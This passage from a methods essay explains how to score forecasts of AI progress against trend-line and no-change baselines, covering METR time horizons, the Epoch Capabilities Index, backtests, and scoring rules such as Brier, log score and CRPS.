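When a question names a benchmark, the baseline extends the trend on that benchmark. A vaguer milestone, such as AI doing most of a profession's work, needs a substitute measure, and the choice affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. A trend in coding may therefore be too steep a baseline for legal work.

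A measure also has to mean the same thing throughout the series. Farmer and Lafond call electricity a favourable case, because a kilowatt-hour in 1990 is the same as one today. They call television sets an unfavourable case, because their quality improved so much. For AI, Brundage recommends thinking of several "states of the art", since the best result on a consumer's computer and the best on the world's largest cluster are different records. The baseline should use the same record as the forecast question.

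Forecasters can also plot progress against effort, such as cumulative production, instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches for a range of technologies and found that their forecast errors usually had the same direction and a similar size. Time is the simpler choice because future production would itself have to be forecast.

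The scale should depend on the type of quantity. Revenue, computing power and METR's time horizon belong on a logarithmic scale, but the ECI already rises in a roughly straight line, so Epoch AI uses it without transforming it. Percentage scores belong in log-odds, where a rise from 50% to 73% is as large as one from 73% to 88%.

Scores of 0% and 100% become infinite when converted to log-odds. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark results, moves such scores slightly inward before converting them. The size of this adjustment strongly affects a trend line. If the invented series had started at 0% instead of 8%, replacing the zero with 1% would give a forecast of 90%, and replacing it with 0.1% would give 96%. Starting the window at the first score clearly above zero is safer.

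Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 25% on average, so the true floor is above zero. For WeirdML, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing score from the raw score and divided by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing score. On the four-option test, the same adjustment would turn a raw score of 40% into (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%, which the scorer would then convert into log-odds.

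### How far back to look

A longer window of past data averages out lucky and unlucky periods but responds more slowly when the pace changes. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the window from 4 past changes to 16, which favours using all the data. But using all the data works only if the underlying pace is steady, and the pace of AI progress has not been.

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates of the time horizon at 50% success, with three growth rates that depend on the start date of the fit. The table below shows one year of growth at each rate, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the longest in those estimates.

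| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

All three baselines are log-linear and use the same evaluator's data, but the highest forecast is almost five times the lowest. Anyone who compares a forecaster with "the METR trend" has to specify which baseline they mean.

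Starting the baseline's window where the pace changed can introduce hindsight. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so a baseline starting in April 2024 would look well chosen today. But by the end of June 2024, only three record-setting models had come out since the change, and they had raised the record by just a few points, which was too little evidence for anyone to have identified the break.

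A fixed length avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on where the breaks turn out to be. Two or three years of half-yearly values give four to six steps, enough to calculate an interval. If a benchmark is too new for that, the scorer uses whatever values exist. With only one earlier value, the scorer can calculate a slope but can't estimate K. With no earlier values, the only baseline is persistence.

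### Which models to include, and where to start

Most forecasting questions are about the best score, so the baseline should use only record-setting models. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Models released in the following weeks scored lower, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and, on 2 August, Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4. A persistence baseline that started from the newest model on 2 August would have been 6.1 points below the record. For a question about one company or about freely downloadable models, the baseline should use the records within that group.

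A model is more likely to set a record if its measured score happens to be too high, so measured records tend to be slightly above the true ones. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5's ECI record by 0.3 points, but the 90% confidence interval for its score was more than three points wide.

Companies also release models at irregular intervals, but the random walk needs steps that cover equal lengths of time. If each new record counts as one step, a busy spring can contain several steps and a quiet year only one. The scorer should instead take the best score at the end of each quarter or half-year. Epoch AI made a similar correction when it tested for acceleration. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held under all four.

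The starting value could be the latest record, an average of recent results or the height of the fitted line on the origin date. The latest value has good support. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) gave 19 language models questions from different years. A model's score on the latest year's questions predicted its score on the next year's with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did. This suggests that older results become less useful for prediction, although the study doesn't measure AI progress, because the models stayed the same while the questions changed.

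A forecaster might start from the fitted line because the latest value may be badly measured. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and a forecast that starts from 320 carries any error in that figure forward in full. The choice hardly matters in the invented series, where a log-odds line fitted to all six scores gives a forecast of 78.1% and starting from the latest score gives 78.8%. The latest value is the better default because it is easier to check, and because the gain from a real breakthrough, such as a new kind of model, lasts into the following year.

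A baseline can't use figures that were revised after the forecast was made. METR's January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because recent models' horizons rose and older ones' fell, the doubling time for the trend since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. A baseline for a forecast made in autumn 2025 should use 138 minutes and the old growth rate, even if METR resolves the question with new figures.

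### Choosing a baseline after the fact

Linear drift and the log-odds line can each use a window of one to five steps, so with persistence there are eleven possible baselines for the invented series. Persistence gives 56%, and the other ten give forecasts between 75% and 88%. If the actual result is anywhere from 74% to 84%, at least one of the eleven is within two points of it. A scorer who chooses the baseline after seeing such a result can therefore show that "a simple trend" nearly got it right, or flatter the forecasters by choosing persistence, which misses by at least 18 points.

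Choosing a baseline rule separately for each question makes this worse. Suppose rule A misses by 4 points on one question and 12 on another, while rule B misses by 12 and 4. Both rules miss by 8 on average, so a forecaster who misses by 6 both times has beaten them. But if the scorer uses rule A for the first question and rule B for the second, the baseline misses by only 4 each time, and the forecaster appears to do worse than the baseline.

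This can happen without any wish to deceive. Nau warns in *Principles and risks of forecasting* that people who study a promising set of data may see patterns that aren't really there. Even a real pattern may be one that nobody could have used at the time. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight kinds of curve, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was best for the three accelerating measures. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024, so a forecaster that summer could not have drawn a line for them.

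The choice of questions can also favour trend lines. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They wanted to study technologies that improve, but someone forecasting partway through the period could not have known which ones would. Scoring AI forecasts only on benchmarks where progress continued would give the trend baseline the same advantage.

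The remedy is to write down one rule and apply it to every question before calculating any errors. For the forecasts of 2016 to 2026, the rule could be to take the best eligible score at the end of each half-year, use the last five steps (or as many as exist), and start from the latest value known on the origin date. It would convert percentage scores to log-odds and quantities with no upper limit to logarithms, and use a base rate for events with no measurable trend.

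Anyone who writes such a rule in 2026 already knows that AI improved quickly, which could influence the choice even if nobody checks individual results. Borrowing from older work limits that influence. Farmer and Lafond published their method in 2015, so they can't have adjusted it to fit the next decade. They used five steps for every technology, mainly because a short window let them run thousands of test forecasts.

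Where two rules are equally reasonable, the scorer can report the result against both. Suppose a forecaster expected METR's time horizon to grow tenfold in a year, and it grew eightfold. Measured by ratios, her forecast is closer to the actual growth than the lines that start in 2019 and 2024, but not as close as the one that starts in 2023. If the scorer reports only one comparison, readers can't tell that the verdict depends on the starting year.

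## Checking how well trend lines do on their own

Researchers can test a trend line on past data by hiding the later part of a series, forecasting it from the earlier part, and comparing the forecast with the hidden data. Statisticians call this hindcasting or backtesting. Some researchers have also published trend forecasts for AI in advance, and enough time has passed to check those too.

### Twenty years ahead with the costs of technologies

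The largest hindcast covers the 53 technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond collected. They started from every year that had at least five yearly changes before it, calculated the trend from the last five, and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Many of them share most of their data, so Farmer and Lafond judged the errors against simulated cost histories with the same overlaps.

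The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts when it allows for runs of good and bad years. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often enough or by enough to make the forecasts useless.

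By the same formula, a typical ten-year error is about seven times K, the size of a typical yearly shock. For transistors, that is a factor of 5.5, which is small compared with a fall in cost of about 150-fold per decade. For solar modules, the typical error is a factor of about 3, while the trend is a fall of only 2.7-fold per decade.

The formula also shows when a trend line should beat a forecast of no change. Future shocks add equally to the errors of both forecasts. The no-change forecast also misses the whole drift, μτ, while the trend forecast misestimates it, typically by Kτ/√m. So the trend line is better on average when the yearly drift is larger than K/√m. With five past changes, the drift has to be at least 0.45 times a typical shock, or about 0.6 times at long horizons if good and bad years cluster as they did in these data. The ratio of drift to typical shock is 2.1 for transistors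 and 0.67 for solar modules. For aluminium it is 0.25, so repeating the last price would be the better rule.

Extending costs along cumulative production instead of time made forecasts only slightly more accurate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*.

### Atari scores in 2016 and 2017

An early test on AI itself used Atari video games. Researchers trained systems on several dozen games and reported the median score across them, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional games tester. In April 2016, Brundage extended the past medians with a straight line and an exponential curve, and in May he forecast a score of 190–250% for the end of the year. Two new results were near the bottom and the top of that range, and he judged the forecast about right. A year later, however, he gave the best 2016 score as about 250% for systems tuned game by game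 and about 150% for systems that used the same settings in every game, so the forecast was too high under the stricter same-settings rule.

Brundage gave an 80% chance that the median Atari score at the end of 2017 would be 300–500%, and a 60% chance that it would be 400–500%. A system called Ape-X reached 434%. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) marked both forecasts correct, along with a third about the mean score. But Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the grading, pointed out that Ape-X used much more computing power than earlier systems. He thought all three forecasts would have failed with equal computing power. The best median with resources like those of 2016 was 223%, and a no-change forecast of 150% would have been closer to that than the middle of either of Brundage's ranges.

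Brundage graded his twelve resolved forecasts for 2017 with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. He scored 0.22. The three Atari extrapolations alone scored 0.12, while the other nine forecasts, which relied more on experts' opinions and his own impressions, scored 0.26. That favours the trend lines, but three forecasts about one set of games are close to a single test. Their score worsens to 0.45 if they are judged by Bellemare's stricter comparison. Brundage also drew his ranges by eye, so they involved some human judgment.

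### Benchmark scores

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) extended trend lines along training compute instead of time. He used results from eleven model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, and forecast the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year. Over that increase, the forecasts missed the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, by an average of 6 percentage points. They missed scores on individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection by 18 points. Sudden jumps on single tasks partly cancel out in an average, so a trend line is harder to beat on a broad benchmark than on a narrow one.

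AI companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so a forecaster today usually has only their release dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts based on compute and forecasts based on release dates. Its simplest method using dates fits an S-curve directly to the record scores, which amounts to a log-odds baseline. Other methods first forecast a measure of general ability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The measure is either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, or the main common factor in the model's scores on several benchmarks.

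For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Measure of general ability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
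|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using a measure of general ability made the forecasts from release dates more accurate, probably for the same reason that Owen's averages were more predictable than single tasks. But some of the test periods were only two months long, and the paper doesn't give the error of a no-change forecast, which could be hard to beat over that short a period.

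Their published forecasts for January 2026 are a harder test. They used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was 6 points too high. A no-change forecast would have been off by 19 points, so the trend line's error was about a third as large. The trend line was also within a point of the median human forecast in AI Digest's survey.

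The forecast for RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills, was too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and thought AI would match the human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best result by the end of 2025 was 1.13, though on only five of the seven tasks. Part of the miss arose because the forecast was based on runs in which METR had put little effort into the software surrounding the models, while the outcome was the best result anyone had reported.

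The tools a model uses can affect its score as much as a year of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. When fitted only to results from the simple tools, the same forecasting method predicted a score of 54% for January 2026 instead of 87%.

### METR's time horizon as a live test

In March 2025, METR published a seven-month doubling time for the horizon at 50% success, and every model released since then tests that trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, the record would have reached 137 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes. The trend forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1, but a no-change forecast would have been too low by a factor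 of 5.2.

The faster pace was already visible in August, when Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

METR's January 2026 revision cut the doubling time for models since 2023 to 131 days, mostly because METR retested existing models on a different set of tasks. METR increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those long tasks and estimated the rest. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR hadn't retested any models from before 2023, so that trend combines old measurements with new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the two versions of the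 task set therefore measure slightly different trends.

The new set was soon nearly saturated as well, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours.

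On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days).

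These results let us check the three trends in METR's January data. Each trend in the table starts from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 320 minutes, with days counted from 19 December 2025, when METR first published a result for that model.

| Forecast | 8 May 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling in 196 days) | 9 hours | 17 hours |
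| Trend since 2023 (131 days) | 11 hours | 32 hours |
| Trend since 2024 (89 days) | 16 hours | 73 hours |
| Reported result | At least 16 hours | About 40 hours |

All three trends were more accurate than a forecast of no change. The steepest trend was closest in May, and the middle one was closest in November. The trend with the longest history had the largest error of the three on both dates, whereas longer histories had made Farmer and Lafond's forecasts more accurate. The November comparison is rough because "a working week" is a round figure and the tasks had changed again.

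The new results also show that the trend applies to a narrow range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend would therefore be a poor baseline for a forecast about research judgment.

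### Training compute, where the line was too steep

Extending the best-known trend in training compute gave forecasts that were much too high. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year.

Later measurements found slower growth. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. Pimpale and colleagues cite a doubling time of about nine months from the same study for the largest training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled every five to six months.

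Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over several years. The OpenAI trend's 3.4-month doubling time gives 200,000-fold growth in five years, while six months gives 1,000-fold growth and nine months only 100-fold. If compute grew 1,000-fold, the OpenAI trend would be too high by a factor of 200, but a no-change forecast would be worse, too low by a factor of 1,000. If compute grew 100-fold, the trend would be too high by a factor of 2,000, and the no-change forecast would be closer, too low by a factor of 100.

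OpenAI's series was short and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. Such a high value at the end of a short series makes the fitted line steeper. The pace was also too expensive to sustain for long. Suppose a training run costs $1 million and computing becomes ten times cheaper over the next five years. Sustaining a 3.4-month doubling time would still raise the cost of a run to about $20 billion. Farmer and Lafond had noticed a related problem in their own field, where production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

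### When the lines broke

A short history makes it hard to tell a lasting trend from a burst of progress, and an error in the slope makes the forecast more wrong the further the line extends. Most of the AI tests in which trend lines beat a forecast of no change covered about a year or less, so they are weak support for extending the same lines to 2035.

Ceilings cause a different problem, because forecasters can rarely tell where the ceiling is from data collected before a slowdown. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve to time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. Percentage scores have an obvious limit, but scores on other tests may not. Pimpale and colleagues had to assume a maximum of 1.67 on RE-Bench, based on its developers' estimates of what was achievable. Brundage noted that Atari scores must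 have some upper limit because each game runs for a fixed time, but he hadn't worked out what it was.

Changes in training method can make a trend line too low. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that had improved through larger initial training, and warned that reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1, might progress faster. Their RE-Bench forecast was too low, but their SWE-Bench forecast was too high, so they could not have corrected every line just by knowing about the new method in advance. The effect also depends on the measure. A separate METR assessment in November 2026, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The time horizon shows no such jump, since its latest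 doubling time of about 110 days is no shorter than METR's earlier estimates for models since 2024.

Some apparent breaks come from how progress is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The record passed through the easier range as it rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain part of the acceleration in 2024. This effect can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the record has stayed well above 30 minutes.

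Even with the same tasks, the choice of statistical method can change the results. METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' horizons at 50% success by up to 35%, and raise those at 80% success by up to 100%. METR also corrected a modelling error in March 2026, which reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 35% cut equals about 80 days of progress. That matters little for a forecast several years ahead, but it can change whether a forecast for the next quarter beat the trend.

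## Computing the scores and judging the differences

The choice of error measure can determine whether a forecast beat its baseline. In the formulas below, f is the forecast, b is the baseline's forecast and y is the outcome.

### Measuring a single miss

The simplest measure is the absolute error, |f − y|. It works for benchmark scores in the middle of their range and for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because Epoch AI built the index so that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

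For a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as revenue or computing power, the scorer takes logarithms first:

|ln f − ln y|

At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue would reach about $17 billion a year later. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gives the outcome as $30.5 billion. Her log error is ln(30.5/17), or 0.58, so she was off by a factor of 1.8. A forecast of $55 billion would have been too high by about the same factor and would have about the same log error, but its dollar error would be almost twice as large as hers ($24.5 billion against $13.5 billion). Logarithms also suit her method, because she made the forecast by multiplying the starting figure by a growth factor.

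For percentage scores, the scorer can compare log-odds:

|L(f) − L(y)|, where L(p) = ln(p/(1−p))

Measuring errors in log-odds makes a miss of the same number of percentage points count for more near 0% and 100%. A forecast of 99% and an outcome of 97% give an error of 1.12, slightly more than a forecast of 50% and an outcome of 75%. The statistical model behind the ECI gives a reason to accept this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, and each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve relating ability to score. On each curve, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds of the score, so an error in log-odds is roughly an error about ability.

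That holds only if the scorer knows the benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath and rescales its scores to allow for them. With a true ceiling of 57%, a raw score of 50% becomes 88%, and its log-odds rise from 0 to about 2.

For a milestone, the error is the forecast date minus the actual date, in months, so a positive number means the milestone came sooner than forecast. If a forecaster expected a milestone in June 2026 and it still hasn't happened by early December, the scorer can record only that the forecast was at least five months too early. Leaving such cases out would make optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are, because their largest errors are often on milestones that haven't happened yet.

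The skill score compares any of these errors with the baseline's:

skill = 1 − |f − y| / |b − y|

A perfect forecast scores 1, a tie with the baseline scores 0, and a forecast that did worse than the baseline scores below 0.

### A worked case: the ECI in 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best ECI score at the end of the year would be 169. Gemini 3 Pro then held the record at 154, and she noted that the record had been growing by 15.5 points a year. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

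| Forecast | Predicted record | Error so far | Cotra's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 154 | 20 | 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 |
| Trend | 154 + 15.5 = 169.5 | 4.5 | 1 − 5/4.5 = −0.11 |
| Cotra | 169 | 5 | |

Cotra's forecast and the trend line both predicted most of the rise, but the trend line was half a point closer. Her forecast was so near the trend that it could hardly have been much more or less accurate than the trend line. We can therefore learn little about her judgment from the result, except that she chose not to bet on an acceleration.

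The errors can also be expressed in time. At the 15 points a year she forecast, the record would have reached 174 around the start of May 2027, between five and six months too late. The trend line would have reached 174 in mid-April.

A percentage error would be meaningless here because Epoch AI chose the numbers on the scale for convenience. An error of five points out of 174 is about 3%, but adding 1,000 to every score would shrink it to 0.4%. The skill score doesn't have this problem, because shifting or stretching the scale changes both errors in the same proportion. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

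Cotra's skill score against the trend is sensitive to small changes in the trend line because it divides her error by the trend's small error. Gemini 3 Pro set its record in November 2025, and a trend line that starts from its release instead of from New Year reaches about 171.3. Cotra's error is still 5 points, but her skill score falls from −0.11 to about −0.9. Scorers should therefore publish the raw errors next to the skill scores.

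The question resolves on 31 December, and a new model could still raise the record. In mid-November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed those two models at the top of the index. If another model reached 177, Cotra's skill would be 0.65 against no change and −0.07 against the trend. Her forecast would beat the trend only if the final figure were below 169.25, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

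That could happen only if the scale changed a lot, and it changes only a little. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI still used both anchors in June 2026. But Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new benchmark results can change the scores of old models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, and in November Bogaart and colleagues had Astra at 169. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* also reports that the index switched from scoring each setting separately to using each model's best result across all settings.

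Suppose changes like these account for 3 of the 20 points gained since January. On January's scale, the record would be 171, and the errors would be 17 for no change, 1.5 for the trend and 2 for Cotra. Her skill would rise to 0.88 against no change but fall to −0.33 against the trend, even though her error would be smaller. A scorer who saved the January data can check for such changes by comparing Gemini 3 Pro's January score with its current one.

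Indexes with similar names are also easy to confuse. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) quotes an Anthropic post that gives Fable 5.2 an "AECI" of 179.4. AECI is a different index, and using that figure by mistake would double Cotra's error.

### Scoring probabilities

For a stated probability p and an outcome o (1 or 0), the two usual scores are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

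Lower is better for both scores, and the scorer averages them over many questions. Both are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes q and states p, the expected Brier score is q(1−q) + (p−q)², which is lowest when p equals q. The plain gap |p − o| isn't proper, because a forecaster who believes an event is 30% likely expects a gap of 0.42 if she answers 30% and only 0.30 if she answers 0%.

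The XPT forecasts of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad show how differently the two scores treat small probabilities. The table also includes two fixed rules.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, set at 1% | 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

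Under the Brier score, the superforecasters barely differ from the 1% rule. Under the logarithmic score, they differ clearly, because their 2.3% forecast is more than double the rule's 1%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better measure for rare events, as long as forecasters and baselines have the same minimum probability above 0%.

Whether an answer of 8.6% scores better than 1% depends on how often the events happen. If a set of questions contains many unlikely events, a forecaster who always answers 8.6% gets a better Brier score than one who always answers 1% only if more than 4.8% of the events happen. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 3.6%, or one event in 28. The choice of questions can therefore decide whether a no-change rule scores well or badly.

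### Scoring intervals and distributions

The coverage of 80% intervals is the share of outcomes that fall inside them. For a well-calibrated forecaster answering n independent questions, coverage has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 9 percentage points for 20 questions and 15 for seven. Such a forecaster could easily capture only four outcomes out of seven by chance.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards precision as well as coverage:

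CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less. H(x) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 at or above it, which is what a perfect forecast would look like. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves over all values of x, so it is small when the forecaster put most of the probability close to the outcome. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast and equals the absolute error for a point forecast, so a scorer can use it to compare a full distribution with a single-number baseline.

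Surveys usually collect only a few percentiles, but these are enough for a rough version. For each percentile τ (written as a fraction) with a forecast value of q, the scorer calculates

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q, or (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

The CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all percentiles. In the earlier example, Ben's three percentiles were 50%, 60% and 75%, and the outcome was 72%. His losses are 2.2, 6 and 0.3, and twice their average is 5.7. Ana gave only one number, 60%, so her score is her error, 12. Ben does better because he allowed for a higher result. But if he had widened his interval to 10%–99%, his score would have worsened to 9.9. If the outcome had been exactly 60%, Ana would have scored a perfect 0, and Ben would have scored 1.7 because he had allowed for other results.

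Cotra gave 20th and 80th percentiles for several of her 2026 forecasts but not for the ECI, so only her median can count there.

### The pace of progress

Readers of a scenario usually want to know how fast reality is moving along the path it describes. The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. As a formula, this is

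pace = (time the scenario needed to reach today's actual level) / (time that has actually passed)

Suppose a scenario starts with a time horizon of one hour, which rises to two hours after 6 months, four after 9 months and eight after 12 months. The actual horizon is four hours after 12 months. The scenario reached four hours after 9 months, so the pace is 9/12, or 0.75.

A simpler version divides the actual change by the predicted change. The two versions agree if the predicted path is a straight line, but otherwise the simpler one depends on the scale. In the same example, counting doublings gives a pace of 0.67, because two of the three predicted doublings happened. Counting hours gives 0.43, because the actual increase was three hours and the predicted increase was seven. The version based on time gives 0.75 on any scale, so it is the safer choice for a scenario that predicts acceleration.

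The multiplier has no baseline in it, so a pace near 1 doesn't show that a scenario beat a trend line. For a straight-line prediction with a pace of r, though, the skill against a no-change forecast follows directly:

skill = 1 − |1/r − 1|

At a pace of 0.65, the skill is 0.46. At 0.5 it is zero, and below that a no-change forecast would have been closer. A forecast of too little progress can't do worse than no change, and is still slightly better even if progress is ten times as fast as predicted. For Cotra's ECI forecast, a record that stayed at 174 until the end of the year would give a pace of 20/15, or 1.33, and a skill of 0.75, as before. The trend line's pace would be 1.29, which is closer to 1.

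The overall score depends on how the multipliers are averaged. If one quantity moves twice as fast as predicted and another half as fast, the two errors are equal and opposite, but the ordinary average of the multipliers is 1.25. Their geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1. The AI Futures Project got an overall pace of 58–66% when it averaged within categories before combining them, and 75–84% when it counted every prediction separately.

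### When the winner depends on the measure

The outcome for the SWE-Bench question in AI Digest's survey for 2025 was 80.9%. The table compares the median forecast with no-change forecasts from the two possible starting values, o3's 71.7% and the eligible 62%.

| Forecast | Predicted score | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 88% | 7.1 | 0.55 |
| No change from 71.7% | 71.7% | 9.2 | 0.51 |
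| No change from 62% | 62% | 18.9 | 0.95 |

With a starting score of 71.7%, the survey median beats the no-change forecast in points, with a skill of 0.23, but loses to it in log-odds, with a skill of −0.07. The reversal is easiest to see in the share of problems that AI failed to solve. The survey median implied that 12% would remain unsolved, but 19.1% did, which is 1.6 times as many. The no-change forecast implied 28.3%, or 1.5 times the actual share. With the eligible starting score of 62%, the survey median wins on both measures, so that result is much firmer. The scorer should choose the main measure in advance, as with the baseline rule.

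The way the scorer combines questions can matter even more. On the same survey's question about the country's top problem, the median forecast missed by 1.375 points and the no-change forecast by 0.225, for a skill of −5.1. On OSWorld, the median's skill was 0.74. Averaging the two skill scores gives −2.2, which makes the median forecasts look much worse than the baseline. Adding up the errors in points before calculating a single skill score gives 0.71, but OSWorld determines almost all of that score because its errors were far larger. Adding up the errors in log-odds instead gives 0.31.

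The average of −2.2 is the least useful of these figures. A skill score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so one question on which almost nothing changed can outweigh a dozen good forecasts. Summing errors in log-odds lets both questions meaningfully affect the total. Revenue and computing power need a separate total because their errors are measured in logarithms, and an error of 0.5 there isn't comparable to one of 0.5 in log-odds.

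### Why ten benchmarks are not ten tests

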